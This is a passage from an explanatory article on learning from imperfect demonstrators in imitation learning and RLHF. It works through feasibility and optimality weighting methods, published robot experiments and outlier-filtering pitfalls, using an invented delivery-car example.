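# Learning human preferences from unreliable or partly irrelevant demonstrators

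## What is learning from imperfect demonstrators?

Learning from demonstrations, also called imitation learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a task from recordings of others performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to write down as rules or as a score to maximise. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives safety as another reason, since a robot that learns by trial and error can do damage. The standard methods assume that the demonstrators perform the task almost as well as anyone could, and that they have the same body and circumstances as the machine. Research on imperfect demonstrators covers what happens when either assumption fails. The same problem arises when a machine learns from human judgements, as language models do.

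In an invented example, a delivery car that cannot exceed 60 km/h must learn to drive from a depot to a harbour. Three routes leave the first junction. The coast road takes every car 40 minutes because the speed limit is 60 km/h. The route through the centre takes every car 50 minutes because of the traffic lights. The motorway is 60 km long, so it takes a fast car 30 minutes at 120 km/h and the delivery car an hour.

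The slow car has 100 recorded trips to learn from. Skilled drivers of fast cars made 50 trips to the harbour, 48 by motorway and 2 by the coast. Novices in slow cars made 20 trips there, 13 by the coast, 5 through the centre and 2 by motorway. The other 30 are trips by skilled drivers to an airport off the motorway. In all, 80 of the 100 trips start on the motorway, which is the slow car's worst route.

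### The terms

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including the car's position, its speed and the traffic around it. An *action* is what the driver does in that state, such as pressing the accelerator. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state after an action. They differ between cars, since the same pressure on the accelerator leads to different states in a fast car and a slow one. A *reward function* describes numerically what an agent is trying to achieve. For trips to the harbour, it can be minus one for every ten minutes on the road. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Its quality is its expected *return*, where the return is the sum of rewards along the way, often with later rewards discounted. States, actions, dynamics and rewards together form a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the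 present state and action.

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states, usually with the actions in between. The *demonstrator* is whoever produced it, and the *imitator* is the agent that learns a policy from it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) reserves the word "demonstration" for recordings with actions and calls the others observations. The actions are of little use when the demonstrator and imitator have different bodies, so *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (Cao and Sadigh, 2021) discards them and has the imitator follow only the states.

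### Four ways to learn from people

*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest method. Engineers use supervised learning to train a policy to choose the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, treating that action as correct. Trained on the 100 trips, the car takes the motorway 80% of the time. Even with perfect demonstrators, the method is vulnerable to covariate shift, in which small errors carry the imitator into states that no demonstrator visited, where its errors grow. In one remedy, DAgger, engineers let the imitator drive, ask the expert what they would have done in the states it reached, and retrain it on the enlarged data. This helps only if the expert's answers suit the imitator's car.

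In *adversarial imitation*, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses the discriminator's output D, roughly the probability that a given state and action came from the imitator, to set a cost of log D. The cost is about −0.1 when D is 0.9 and about −2.3 when D is 0.1. Training the imitator to lower this cost therefore makes its behaviour harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's. At the optimum, it visits each combination of state and action as often as the demonstrator did. A version for recordings without actions compares transitions from one state to the next. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) points out that an imitator whose dynamics differ from the demonstrator's may be unable to produce those transitions. For example, if the imitator's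 car is slower than the demonstrator's, the discriminator can identify it by its speed, however well it drives.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for the reward function behind the behaviour. A common simplification treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as minutes on the road or the number of stop signs. The algorithm guesses the weights, computes the best policy for them, compares the result with the recordings and adjusts the weights. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy can fail at junctions the expert never visited, whereas a robot that has learned a reward favouring roads with high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through them. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and weights of zero fit any behaviour because they make every policy equally good. Practical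 algorithms therefore add a tie-breaking rule, such as picking the weights that put the expert ahead of other policies by the widest margin.

In *learning from comparisons*, a machine shows a person two or more trajectories, the person picks one, and the machine infers a reward function from many such choices, without needing a demonstration. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, recommends this for robots because people can often judge behavior well even when they would demonstrate it badly. For example, a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer by remote control. But each choice provides little information compared with a demonstration, which contains an action for every time step. Bıyık's system starts with a few demonstrations to estimate the reward roughly, then refines the estimate with comparisons. Developers of language models use the same principle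 when they have raters, people who compare or score outputs, choose the better of two replies.

### Two formulas for fallible choice

To infer a reward function from people who err, a learner needs an assumption about how they err. The usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*, which *Human irrationality* (2021) describes as the most popular random-choice model in reward inference:

P(a) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), with the sum over all available actions a′.

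Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. The parameter β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. For a slow car at the first junction, with one unit of reward for every ten minutes saved, the formula gives:

| β | Coast road (Q = −4) | Centre (Q = −5) | Motorway (Q = −6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
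| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

In the example, the novices have a β of about 1, and the drivers of the fast cars, for whom the motorway is best, have a β of about 3.

The formula has a principled justification. Suppose we know only that a person's average result is slightly below the best possible. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the Boltzmann distribution fits this condition without adding any further assumption, with a single value of β for each size of shortfall. At β = 1, the drivers in the table lose a little over four minutes per trip on average.

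However, the learner can infer only the product of β and Q. A careful driver who cares little about time and a careless one who cares a lot about it can make the same choices. For this reason, nobody can estimate β without a known reward function to calibrate it against, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports.

For comparisons between two options A and B the standard formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

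P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

It is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. If a rater compares the slow car's trip along the coast (R = −4) with its trip through the centre (R = −5), the gap is 1 and the rater prefers the coast with probability 0.73. If the rater compares the coast with the motorway, the gap is 2 and the probability is 0.88. With no gap, it is 0.5. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change it. Some researchers also assume that raters answer at random a fixed share of the time. In a variant that the same survey credits to Christiano and colleagues, raters follow the formula 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise, so they choose the better option at most 95% of the time, however large the gap.

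### Five faults in the data

In both formulas, the demonstrator's fault is *random error*. For example, a novice misses a turn one day and finds it the next. These errors average out over many recordings. They can also be informative, because how often the demonstrator makes the second-best choice shows how close it is in value to the best.

*Systematic bias* does not average out over many demonstrations. A driver who avoids the motorway for years after one bad jam errs in the same direction every time, so more recordings only make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion. *Human irrationality* includes models of loss aversion, in which losses weigh more than equal gains, and of greed for immediate reward. Bıyık cites evidence that people in risky situations are consistently too cautious or too bold. A single value of β cannot represent this, because β measures overall noisiness.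 *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β so that answers which probably reflect a bias count for less. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the Boltzmann formula cannot account for people's behaviour when the reward is known, running it backwards will not recover the right reward when the reward is unknown.

Novices fall between these two faults, because their errors follow a pattern that changes as they improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning. It first assumes only that the person's average loss per step, measured against the best choice in hindsight, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then work out the best action by guessing whatever the person did last. But for every method of estimating the size of the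 rewards, there is some learner who meets this assumption and on whom the method's total error keeps growing in proportion to the time spent watching. If the person instead follows the Boltzmann formula with ever more accurate estimates of the rewards, counting their choices gives a guarantee for the observer's reward estimates too. How much an observer can learn from a novice thus depends on how the novice learns, which the observer may not know.

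*Different abilities or circumstances* make a demonstration misleading even when the demonstrator makes no mistake. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm with seven movable joints that places a book on a shelf by reaching around a stack of other books. An arm with three joints that copies the movement as closely as it can may hit the stack.

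The airport drivers are imperfect demonstrators because they have *different goals*. They drive well, in suitable cars, but to the wrong place. In one of Bıyık's experiments, people taught a simulated robot to knock a capsule into one of two baskets. Most aimed for the far basket, but three preferred the near one. A learner that fits one reward function to such a group treats their disagreement as noise.

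*Sabotage* is deliberate. For example, a rival firm might contribute trips with pointless detours. Unlike the other four faults, sabotage can be adapted to the engineers' screening, because a saboteur who knows how they screen their data can design recordings that pass.

### Reliability and relevance

The first two faults concern *reliability*, which is how well a demonstrator pursues the goal the learner is meant to learn. The next two concern *relevance*, which is whether a demonstration applies to the learner's own task, abilities and circumstances, however skilled it is. A saboteur can make demonstrations unreliable or irrelevant.

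In the harbour example, the slow car does better by cloning novices in slow cars than experts in fast ones. Its average journey takes about 59 minutes if it clones the experts' 50 trips, 44.5 minutes if it clones the novices' 20 trips, and 56.5 minutes if it clones all 100 trips.

Screening for quality makes things worse. Gammelli and colleagues describe a common filter that keeps only the demonstrations with the highest return. In this example, the fast cars on the motorway earn the highest returns, so a filter that keeps the best 40 trips to the harbour keeps only theirs, and the slow car then takes an hour every time. Cao and Sadigh make the same point with three cars that must get round an obstacle. One turns freely, one turns only at right angles and one cannot turn at all. The freely turning car earns the highest return, on a path the others cannot follow. They conclude that a demonstration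 is worth learning from only if it scores well on both return and feasibility, meaning that the imitator could reproduce it at least approximately. In their set-up, all the agents share a reward function, so a feasibility score does not protect against the airport drivers, whose trips a slow car may be able to copy.

Relevance also depends on the learning method. The fast drivers are bad models for a cloned policy, but their choices show that they want to save time, and a learner that infers this can work out that a slow car should take the coast road. To do so, it must know how fast the drivers' cars can go. If it assumes they drive slow cars, it sees skilled drivers choose a journey of an hour over one of 40 minutes. At β = 3, it would expect that choice about once in 400 trips, so it is more likely to conclude that the drivers strongly prefer motorways.

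The *relevant fraction*, written α, is the share of the data that is relevant to the learner's task. For a slow car that copies routes to the harbour, only the novices' trips are relevant, and α is 0.2. The problem is hard when α is below one half, meaning that most recordings are irrelevant.

One question is whether a learner can tell which demonstrations are relevant without labels, and whether the data alone could ever be enough to decide this. The other is what the answer implies for machines meant to learn human values from human behaviour. People make mistakes, face constraints that a machine does not, and want different things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that the Boltzmann formula, though useful, leaves out too much of how people reason for anyone to infer their values accurately from their behaviour with it.

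## Can a learner filter out demonstrations it could not carry out itself?

A learner can partly filter out demonstrations it could not carry out itself. A robot with a simulator of its own body can try each recorded demonstration, measure how far its attempt falls short, and learn mainly from those it can nearly reproduce. In most published tests, this leads to a better policy. But some unusable demonstrations get through, and they do more damage as their share of the data grows. The filter tests only whether the robot can perform a demonstration, so engineers need other information to decide which feasible demonstrations are worth copying.

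### Following every demonstration as closely as possible

A simpler approach uses no filter. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a slow robot that learns to cross a maze from a fast one. The slow robot cannot repeat the fast one's actions, but it can still learn the route from the recording. The paper's method, SAIL, therefore has the imitator follow the demonstrated states as closely as it can. One neural network learns from the demonstrations to predict the next state, and an *inverse dynamics model* outputs the action that leads from the current state to the predicted one. SAIL also rewards the imitator for visiting the same states overall as the demonstrator, which pulls it back when it strays.

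Liu and colleagues tested SAIL on simulated bodies, including a four-legged "ant". When the imitator was twice as dense as the demonstrator, SAIL reached a return of 5,608, compared with 551 for behavioural cloning and −1,089 for GAIL, the adversarial method of Ho and Ermon. When the imitator's front legs were cut to three quarters of their length, SAIL reached 3,306 and cloning 1,042. Cloning did better only when the imitator was very light, reaching 4,937 to SAIL's 4,335. But in all of these tests, every demonstration came from a standard ant doing the same task and was useful to the altered ant. SAIL has no mechanism for ignoring demonstrations that are not useful to the imitator.

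### Replaying each demonstration

Cao and Sadigh add such a mechanism by scoring each demonstration before the imitator learns from it. They call a transition from one state to the next feasible if the imitator has an action that produces it. Searching all possible actions would take too long, so they train an inverse dynamics model on the imitator's random movements in a simulator. Given any transition, the model outputs an action, which should be the right one if the imitator can make the transition and the closest available one if it can't.

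Then comes the replay. The simulated imitator starts in the first state of the demonstration. At each step, the model receives the imitator's present state and the demonstrator's next state, and the imitator takes the action that the model outputs. This produces a second trajectory, one that the imitator can certainly carry out. Cao and Sadigh compute the average distance F between the two trajectories, state by state, and convert it into a feasibility score:

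w_f = 1 if F < d_min,

w_f = 1 − (F − d_min) / (d_max − d_min) if F lies between the thresholds,

w_f = 0 if F > d_max.

The lower threshold is needed because the inverse dynamics model makes small errors that build up during the replay, so F is above zero even for a feasible demonstration. Cao and Sadigh set this threshold by replaying the imitator's own random movements and taking the smallest distance. To set the upper threshold, they replay the same movements while displacing the imitator slightly at every step, and take the largest distance. The size of the displacement determines how much infeasibility they tolerate. They considered using the largest distance among the demonstrations instead, but this could give positive scores to completely infeasible ones. Using the largest distance among the imitator's undisturbed movements could exclude nearly feasible demonstrations that are still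 useful.

In the harbour example, we can use position on the road as the only measure of distance. When the slow delivery car replays a fast car's motorway trip, the recorded car covers 2 km a minute and the slow car 1 km, so the gap reaches 30 km after 30 minutes and averages 15 km over the trip. If d_min is 0.5 km and d_max is 5 km, the trip scores 0. A motorway trip at 66 km/h would leave an average gap of about 2.7 km and score about 0.5. Trips along the coast road, where the speed limit is 60 km/h for everyone, score 1.

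A novice's motorway trip in a slow car also scores 1, although it is the slowest way to the harbour. Cao and Sadigh therefore multiply the feasibility score by an *optimality score*, based on the return of each demonstration. They don't use the raw return, because it depends on where the trip began. A driver who starts one street from the harbour earns a high return without showing anyone how to get there from the depot. So they compare each return η with the best return f_rec of any feasible demonstration that starts nearby:

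w_o = exp(−(η − f_rec)² / 2σ²).

Without the restriction to feasible demonstrations, the fast cars' 30-minute trips would set the standard for every trip from the depot, and no slow car could meet it. The restriction makes the standard the coast road's 40 minutes, a return of −4. At σ = 1, a trip along the coast then scores 1, a trip through the centre 0.61 and a slow trip by motorway 0.14.

Every transition in a demonstration gets the weight w_f × w_o, and the imitation algorithm samples transitions for training in proportion to it. If the airport trips are left out, the coast road accounts for 15 of the 70 recorded choices at the first junction, or 21%. After weighting, it accounts for 82%. At σ = 0.5 it would account for 96%, because a smaller σ reduces the weight more for the same shortfall.

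### The first tests

Cao and Sadigh ran this method on four simulated tasks and a robot arm, with 1,000 demonstrations for each. In three of these environments, only 1% of the demonstrations came from an optimal policy for the imitator's body. Another 49.5% came from poorly trained agents with the same body, and 49.5% came from optimal agents with a different body. In one of them, the "swimmer", a chain of three links moves forward by bending its two joints. The imitator has one joint fixed, and the demonstrators with a different body have the other fixed.

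Although good demonstrations were very scarce, about half the data came from demonstrators with the right kind of body. In the other two environments, at least 90% did. These tests therefore mostly measured how well the learner handles unreliable demonstrators. The table shows returns after training (higher is better).

| Imitator | GAIL on all data | Feasibility score only | Optimality score only | Both |
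|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, back joint fixed | 20 | 24 | 63 | 122 |
| Swimmer, front joint fixed | 12 | 0.3 | 150 | 167 |
| Ant, legs along the x-axis | −48 | −42 | 689 | 1,979 |
| Ant, legs along the y-axis | 1,152 | 1,621 | 1,389 | 1,709 |
| Real robot arm | −1,177 | −1,203 | −902 | −500 |

The combined method had the highest average return on each of the ten tasks that Cao and Sadigh report. The feasibility score alone helped little, and on four tasks it did worse than GAIL without any filter, probably because it keeps clumsy demonstrations from demonstrators with the same body as the learner, which are all feasible. The optimality score alone reached 90% of the combined method's return for the swimmer with the fixed front joint, but only about a third for the first ant, where adding the feasibility score produced the rest. The feasibility score can therefore add a lot, but in these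 tests it did so alongside an optimality score that required someone to supply the return for each demonstration.

SAIL did worse than GAIL on eight of the ten tasks. On the swimmer, Cao and Sadigh also raised the share of perfect demonstrations step by step. Once it was high enough, GAIL learned the optimal policy without a filter.

### Training a policy to follow the demonstrator

The replay's accuracy depends on the inverse dynamics model, and training that model on random movements prepares it poorly for skilled ones. Cao and colleagues therefore replace the model with a policy that learns by trial and error to follow the demonstrations. In this practice task, which they call a *feasibility Markov decision process* (f-MDP), the imitator has its usual body and actions but a different reward. At each step, it receives a penalty proportional to the distance between its state and the demonstrator's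 state at the same step.

Cao and colleagues first considered starting the practice runs from any recorded state. But the imitator may be unable to reach some of those states, just as a slow car can never be on the motorway at 120 km/h, so they start the runs only from the first state of a demonstration. They train a separate policy for each demonstrator, so engineers must know who recorded each demonstration.

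The score for a demonstration is

w = exp((−Σ γᵗ dₜ − C) / σ),

where dₜ is the distance at step t and C is the best total, −Σ γᵗ dₜ, that the policy achieves on any demonstration. If the best total is −1, another demonstration has a total of −3 and σ is 2, that demonstration scores exp(−1), or 0.37. The discount factor γ, which is 0.9 in all the experiments, makes later steps count for less. Without it, one early deviation would grow through the rest of the trajectory, and all infeasible demonstrations would look equally hopeless. The price is that about 90% of the weight falls on the first 22 steps, so a demonstration that becomes impossible only later can still get a high score.

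The extra training is cheap. The practice task takes about 500,000 simulated steps, compared with about 70 million for the final imitation.

### Tests with mostly unrelated demonstrations

In these experiments, irrelevant data is the main problem. The imitating swimmer can bend its back joint by only 10°. Two related demonstrators, with limits of 12° and 20°, contributed 50 demonstrations each. Two unrelated demonstrators, one that could bend both joints freely and one with a stiff front joint, contributed 500 each. The relevant fraction α is therefore 100 out of 1,100, or 9%. For the other bodies, Cao and colleagues varied the friction under a two-legged walker's feet, the leg strength of a running "half-cheetah", and the gravity acting on a one-legged hopper.

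| Imitator | Related / unrelated demonstrations | GAIL | SAIL | Replay score | f-MDP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 / 1,000 | 31 | −3 | 48 | 74 |
| Walker | 100 / 1,000 | 261 | 19 | 227 | 3,144 |
| Half-cheetah | 50 / 1,000 | 2,444 | −603 | 2,594 | 2,831 |
| Hopper | 100 / 1,000 | 3,010 | −7 | 1,916 | 3,330 |

The f-MDP score gave the best average return in every experiment. In the first walker experiment, the imitator matched the demonstrators' return with this score and failed without it. Cao and colleagues ran each experiment five times and computed p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if two methods were equally good. Against the replay score, the gain was not statistically significant for the swimmer (p = 0.116), the half-cheetah (p = 0.188) or a second walker experiment in which the imitator had ordinary friction (p = 0.297). The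 gains were significant for the hopper, the first walker and a real robot arm. The arm could use only three of its joints, and only 5 of its 48 demonstrations came from an arm with the same restriction.

SAIL came last on all four bodies. Cao and colleagues explain that it follows demonstrated states more strictly than GAIL does, including states far out of the imitator's reach. Following states strictly helped the heavy ant, when all the data was useful, but it does harm when most of the data is not.

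They then varied the number of unrelated demonstrations while keeping the related ones fixed. Every method's return fell as unrelated demonstrations were added, but the f-MDP score still had the highest. In another test, they changed the total amount of data and kept the mixture the same. With a fifth of the data, the f-MDP swimmer scored 68 instead of 74 and the walker 3,138 instead of 3,144. In these tests, the proportion of unrelated demonstrations mattered much more than the total number of demonstrations.

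### How unrelated demonstrations leak through

The sampling rule may be one reason for the decline. The calculations here are based on the formulas and are not a finding of either Cao paper.

Suppose a filter works fairly well, giving 100 related demonstrations a weight of 1 each and 1,000 unrelated ones an average weight of 0.1. Each group then has a total weight of 100, so if all the demonstrations are equally long, half of the transitions that the imitator trains on are still unrelated. The filter has cut their share from 91% to 50%, which may not be enough of a reduction for an algorithm that treats its training data as correct.

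To hold the unrelated share to q, the average weight of an unrelated demonstration, relative to a related one, must be at most

(α / (1 − α)) × (q / (1 − q)).

For α = 1/11 and q = 10%, this is 0.1 × 0.111, or about 0.011, so the filter must separate the two groups by a factor of 90. The required factor is 10 if half of the data is relevant and 990 if only 1% is. A filter that works well on an even mixture can therefore fail, with the same accuracy, when little of the data is relevant.

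Engineers can make the f-MDP score stricter by lowering σ. Halving σ squares every weight, so 0.1 becomes 0.01. But 0.5 also becomes 0.25, so nearly feasible demonstrations from related bodies lose influence too. Lowering σ only helps if the unrelated demonstrations all have low weights. If their average weight of 0.1 comes from 100 demonstrations with a weight of 1 and 900 with a weight of 0, squaring changes nothing, and the imitator still draws half its training data from unrelated demonstrations.

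The f-MDP score has a second weakness. C is the best total that any demonstration achieves, so the best demonstration always scores 1 and gets full weight, even if none of them is feasible. Suppose the three-jointed arm had only recordings of an arm reaching around the stack of books. It would hit the stack whichever recording it followed, but the one with the smallest deviation would still score 1. The replay score avoids this problem because its upper threshold comes from the imitator's own movements. All the demonstrations can score 0, in which case there is nothing to sample and the engineers know that their data is useless.

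### Filtering human movement for humanoid robots

Engineers who train humanoid robots on recordings of people use fixed cut-offs of this kind. *LIMMT* (2026) first rejects any recording that lasts less than half a second or in which a joint moves faster than the robot's can by more than a small margin. Each remaining recording starts with 100 points and loses some for physical faults, such as feet that sink into the floor or limbs that pass through each other. Only recordings that keep at least 90 points go into training, so a dataset full of impossible movements would leave nothing to train on.

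Others also use a trained policy to filter demonstrations, much as Cao and colleagues do. *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation* (2024) describes a simulated robot that tries to imitate 10,000 recorded movements using information that a real robot would lack. If the robot fails even with this advantage, the engineers treat the movement as impossible. About 8,500 movements passed, so α was about 0.85. This is a far easier case than the swimmer, where α was 0.09.

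In *ExBody2*, Ji, Peng and colleagues (2024) train a first policy on all the recordings, measure its lower-body tracking error on each one, and drop those whose error exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold by training new policies on differently filtered sets and testing each on the complete set. A moderate threshold worked best. A strict one left only simple movements, and the policy did not generalise from them, while a lenient one let in too many impossible movements. Because the first policy learns from all the recordings, this method resembles removing outliers by their loss, which relies on most of the data being sound.

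*EGM* (2025) avoids that dependence by starting with a small set of hand-screened movements. A policy trained on this set filtered the full collection down to 10,393 movements, about 27 hours. The small set still gave better training results, which the paper attributes to its quality and variety.

*PHUMA* (2025) reports that a policy trained on its cleaned-up collection tracked 24 test movements on a real humanoid with 16.3% less error than one trained on AMASS, a standard motion-capture dataset. *PHUMA* both removed impossible movements and corrected others when adapting them to the robot's body, so filtering accounts for only part of the improvement.

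### What engineers must supply

All of these methods need more than the recordings to judge feasibility. The methods in both Cao papers require a simulator, or the real environment, in which the imitator can practise, and a sensible way to measure the distance between two states. For the swimmer, straight-line distance worked well, while a measure that compares only the direction of the state vectors did worse. The demonstrators and the imitator must share the same set of states, and in the second paper they must also start from the same ones.

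Both papers also assume a shared reward function, so neither feasibility score would screen out the airport trips. The first paper also requires engineers to supply the return of every demonstration, which is less information than the full reward function but is already a measure of how well each demonstrator did. Its comparison with nearby starting points can also mislead, because two places a few metres apart on opposite sides of a wall may need very different routes. Cao and Sadigh acknowledge that their method would judge both by the same standard.

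The second paper uses neither returns nor the optimality score, so, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, their method cannot deal with demonstrations that are feasible but poor. They expect this to matter most when the demonstrator is more restricted than the imitator. For example, if a fast car learned from slow ones, every trip would be feasible for it, and it would copy their detours.

A robotics laboratory can often meet these requirements, but someone who wants a machine to learn human values has no simulator or agreed reward function.

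### One policy for many demonstrators

In *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations* (2023), Qiu, Wu and colleagues, including Cao, the lead author of both earlier papers, raise an objection to the f-MDP score. If nobody knows who recorded which demonstration, a single policy has to follow all of them, even though different demonstrators may do different things in the same state.

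Suppose half of the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A policy that chooses its action from the current state alone cannot follow both groups. If it goes left, every demonstration that goes right gets a low score, even if the imitator could have performed it. The score then partly measures disagreement among the demonstrators, when it should measure only the imitator's limits. A separate policy for each demonstrator avoids this problem as long as each demonstrator behaves consistently.

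Qiu and colleagues therefore first sort the demonstrations into clusters. They cut two short pieces out of each demonstration and train a network to give similar descriptions to pieces of the same demonstration and different descriptions to pieces of different ones. They then cluster demonstrations with similar descriptions. Within each cluster, an imitator and a discriminator train against each other, as in GAIL. The weight of a demonstrated transition is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it came from the imitator. In the ideal case, this estimate is 0.5 for a transition that the imitator makes as often as the demonstrators do, and 0 for one it never makes.

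In tests on a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker, this method earned the highest return. Filtering with either of the earlier scores did worse than GAIL without a filter. The hopper had 20 related demonstrations and 500 unrelated ones, so α was just under 4%. The poor results for the earlier scores seem to contradict Cao and colleagues, whose score beat GAIL on the same three kinds of body. But the two sets of tests used different mixtures, and Qiu and colleagues withheld the demonstrators' identities. Their explanation, that one policy cannot imitate a mixed group of demonstrators, fits both results. They tested the clustering step separately only in a driving task, where removing it lowered the return.

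Qiu and colleagues assume that the demonstrations would be optimal in the imitator's own environment, which is often false when the imitator's body differs from the demonstrator's. They also warn that the method may need too much computation with hundreds or thousands of clusters. They concede that all the demonstrations could be impossible for the imitator, in which case it would learn a random policy. The weights don't prevent this, because the method rescales them to sum to one before sampling, so even if all of them are tiny, the imitator trains on the least bad transitions as if they were good.

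### Feasibility from the robot's own experience

Two methods from 2026 handle tasks that people demonstrate by hand, without steering the robot. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* still relies on learned models of the robot's dynamics, but uses them during the recording. The demonstrator gets feedback on how feasible the movement is for the robot and can correct the movement, so less of the recorded data is unusable.

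Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, judge feasibility from the movements a robot makes while it learns from the demonstrations by adversarial imitation. Any movement the robot makes is evidently feasible for it, so the method needs no dynamics model or separate round of practice. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct these movements. It reconstructs familiar movements well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a demonstrated transition with a small reconstruction error is probably feasible. The method gives such transitions more weight in training the discriminator. Early on, only movements close to the robot's first attempts get much weight, but more of the demonstrations come within its range as it improves.

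In a simple test, a point had to travel 8 metres without exceeding its speed limit. Half of the 20 demonstrations were too fast. The new method reached the goal in 90% of trials, compared with 15% for the same adversarial method without weights. In another test, the demonstrations followed five different paths, only two of which were feasible. The new method succeeded in 100% of trials and the unweighted method in 50%.

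The team then recorded 30 demonstrations by hand for a four-legged robot that walks up to an object and picks it up. Some deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts that the robot would struggle to copy. In simulation, with the object in random positions, the robot succeeded in 86% of trials with the weights and 35% without. On the real robot, it succeeded in 70–80% of trials with the weights and 10–20% without. The real-robot figures are rough because there were only ten trials for each position, but the gap was wide in all four settings.

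In the point test, 40–50% of the demonstrations were feasible, a much larger share than in the swimmer test, but the weights suggest how the method might perform with a smaller share. At the end of training on the five paths, feasible demonstrations had an average weight of 0.72, about ten times the 0.07 average for infeasible ones. With 20 feasible and 30 infeasible demonstrations, the infeasible ones would have about 13% of the total weight. If they outnumbered the feasible ones by ten to one, they would have about half, as in the invented example of leakage.

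Takebayashi and colleagues conclude that the weights separate the two groups better as the robot gains experience. The difference between the average weights does grow, but their ratio, which determines how much influence the infeasible demonstrations have, shrinks from about 43 to 10 on the five paths and from about 9 to 7 in the speed test. One cause may be that the thresholds for high and low weights depend on the demonstrations' own errors, and that the method loosens these thresholds during training. Thresholds set this way would also give some demonstrations substantial weight even if none were feasible.

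Giving infeasible demonstrations little weight is not enough for the learner to succeed, though. Takebayashi and colleagues also adapted an older weighting method for comparison. On the five paths, it gave infeasible demonstrations an average weight of only 0.001, but the point reached the goal in just 20% of trials. The feasible demonstrations had an average weight of 0.3, less than half their weight under the new method, so the older method may have suppressed too much of the useful data.

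The new method considers only the robot's own motion. Whether a movement is possible also depends on terrain, obstacles and the positions of objects, which Takebayashi and colleagues leave for future work. If a slow car has often driven at 60 km/h, the method would give a high weight to a recorded trip at that speed, even if the road has since closed.

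## Why does removing outliers fail when most demonstrations are irrelevant?

Removing outliers fails when most demonstrations are irrelevant because the method keeps demonstrations that agree with the rest of the data and discards those that don't. If the irrelevant demonstrations agree with one another, the method discards the relevant ones as outliers. If the irrelevant demonstrations all differ, a small group of relevant ones can still be identified because only they agree with one another. The result therefore depends on both the relevant fraction α and how similar the irrelevant demonstrations are.

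Engineers have a good reason to try it anyway. Unlike the feasibility scores, many outlier filters need only the recordings.

### The common recipe

The usual approach, called *trimming*, is to fit a model to all the data, drop the examples it fits worst, and fit it again to the rest. Some methods give the worst-fitting examples less weight instead of dropping them.

In an invented example, 100 recorded cars reach the same junction. Ten relevant demonstrations steer 10 degrees left, recorded as −1, and 90 irrelevant ones steer 10 degrees right, recorded as +1. A model that minimises the squared error outputs the mean, 0.8. The relevant demonstrations are 1.8 away from it and the irrelevant ones only 0.2, so trimming the 10% of demonstrations with the largest errors removes exactly the ten relevant ones. The refitted model outputs 1 and fits the remaining data perfectly, so an engineer who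 looks only at the error would think the filter had worked.

A *robust loss* keeps all the data but limits the influence of large errors. For example, minimising the absolute error instead of the squared error gives the median instead of the mean. A few extreme values can shift the mean by any amount, but they barely move the median, which stays within the range of the good data as long as more than half of the data is good. With 90 cars turning right, the median is +1.

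### When the irrelevant demonstrations disagree

Now suppose the 90 irrelevant cars are going to many different places, and their steering is spread evenly from −4.5 to 4.5. The ten relevant cars still steer at −1. A method that looks for the densest cluster can slide a window 0.2 units wide across the steering values and count the demonstrations inside it. It finds 12 around −1, ten of them relevant, and about two everywhere else.

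| Method | Output if the 90 agree | Output if the 90 scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Trim the worst 10%, then refit | 1 | −0.2 |
| Median | 1 | −0.5 |
| Densest cluster | 1 | −1 |

With α at 0.1 in both columns, only the densest cluster gives the right answer, and it does so only when the irrelevant demonstrations are scattered. Trimming does badly even then, because it removes cars at both ends of the range and leaves the average close to straight ahead.

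This method needs the relevant demonstrations to outnumber only the largest group of irrelevant ones that agree with each other. If ten cars were relevant, it would choose them over ten irrelevant groups of nine, but it would choose a single irrelevant group of 11 over them.

Choosing the densest cluster can fail even when most demonstrations are relevant. Suppose that 60 relevant cars steer left at angles spread evenly between −1.5 and −0.5, and 40 irrelevant cars all steer at exactly +1. A window 0.2 wide contains about 12 cars on the left and all 40 at +1, so the densest cluster is the irrelevant cars. The median of all 100 angles is about −0.7, which is a reasonable left turn.

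Irrelevant demonstrations often agree with one another because demonstrators with the same goal or the same kind of body tend to behave alike. The airport drivers in the harbour example all take the motorway. In the swimmer experiment by Cao and colleagues, each unrelated body contributed ten times as many demonstrations as each related one, so a search for the largest consistent group would probably have selected demonstrations from an unrelated body.

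### What three methods assume

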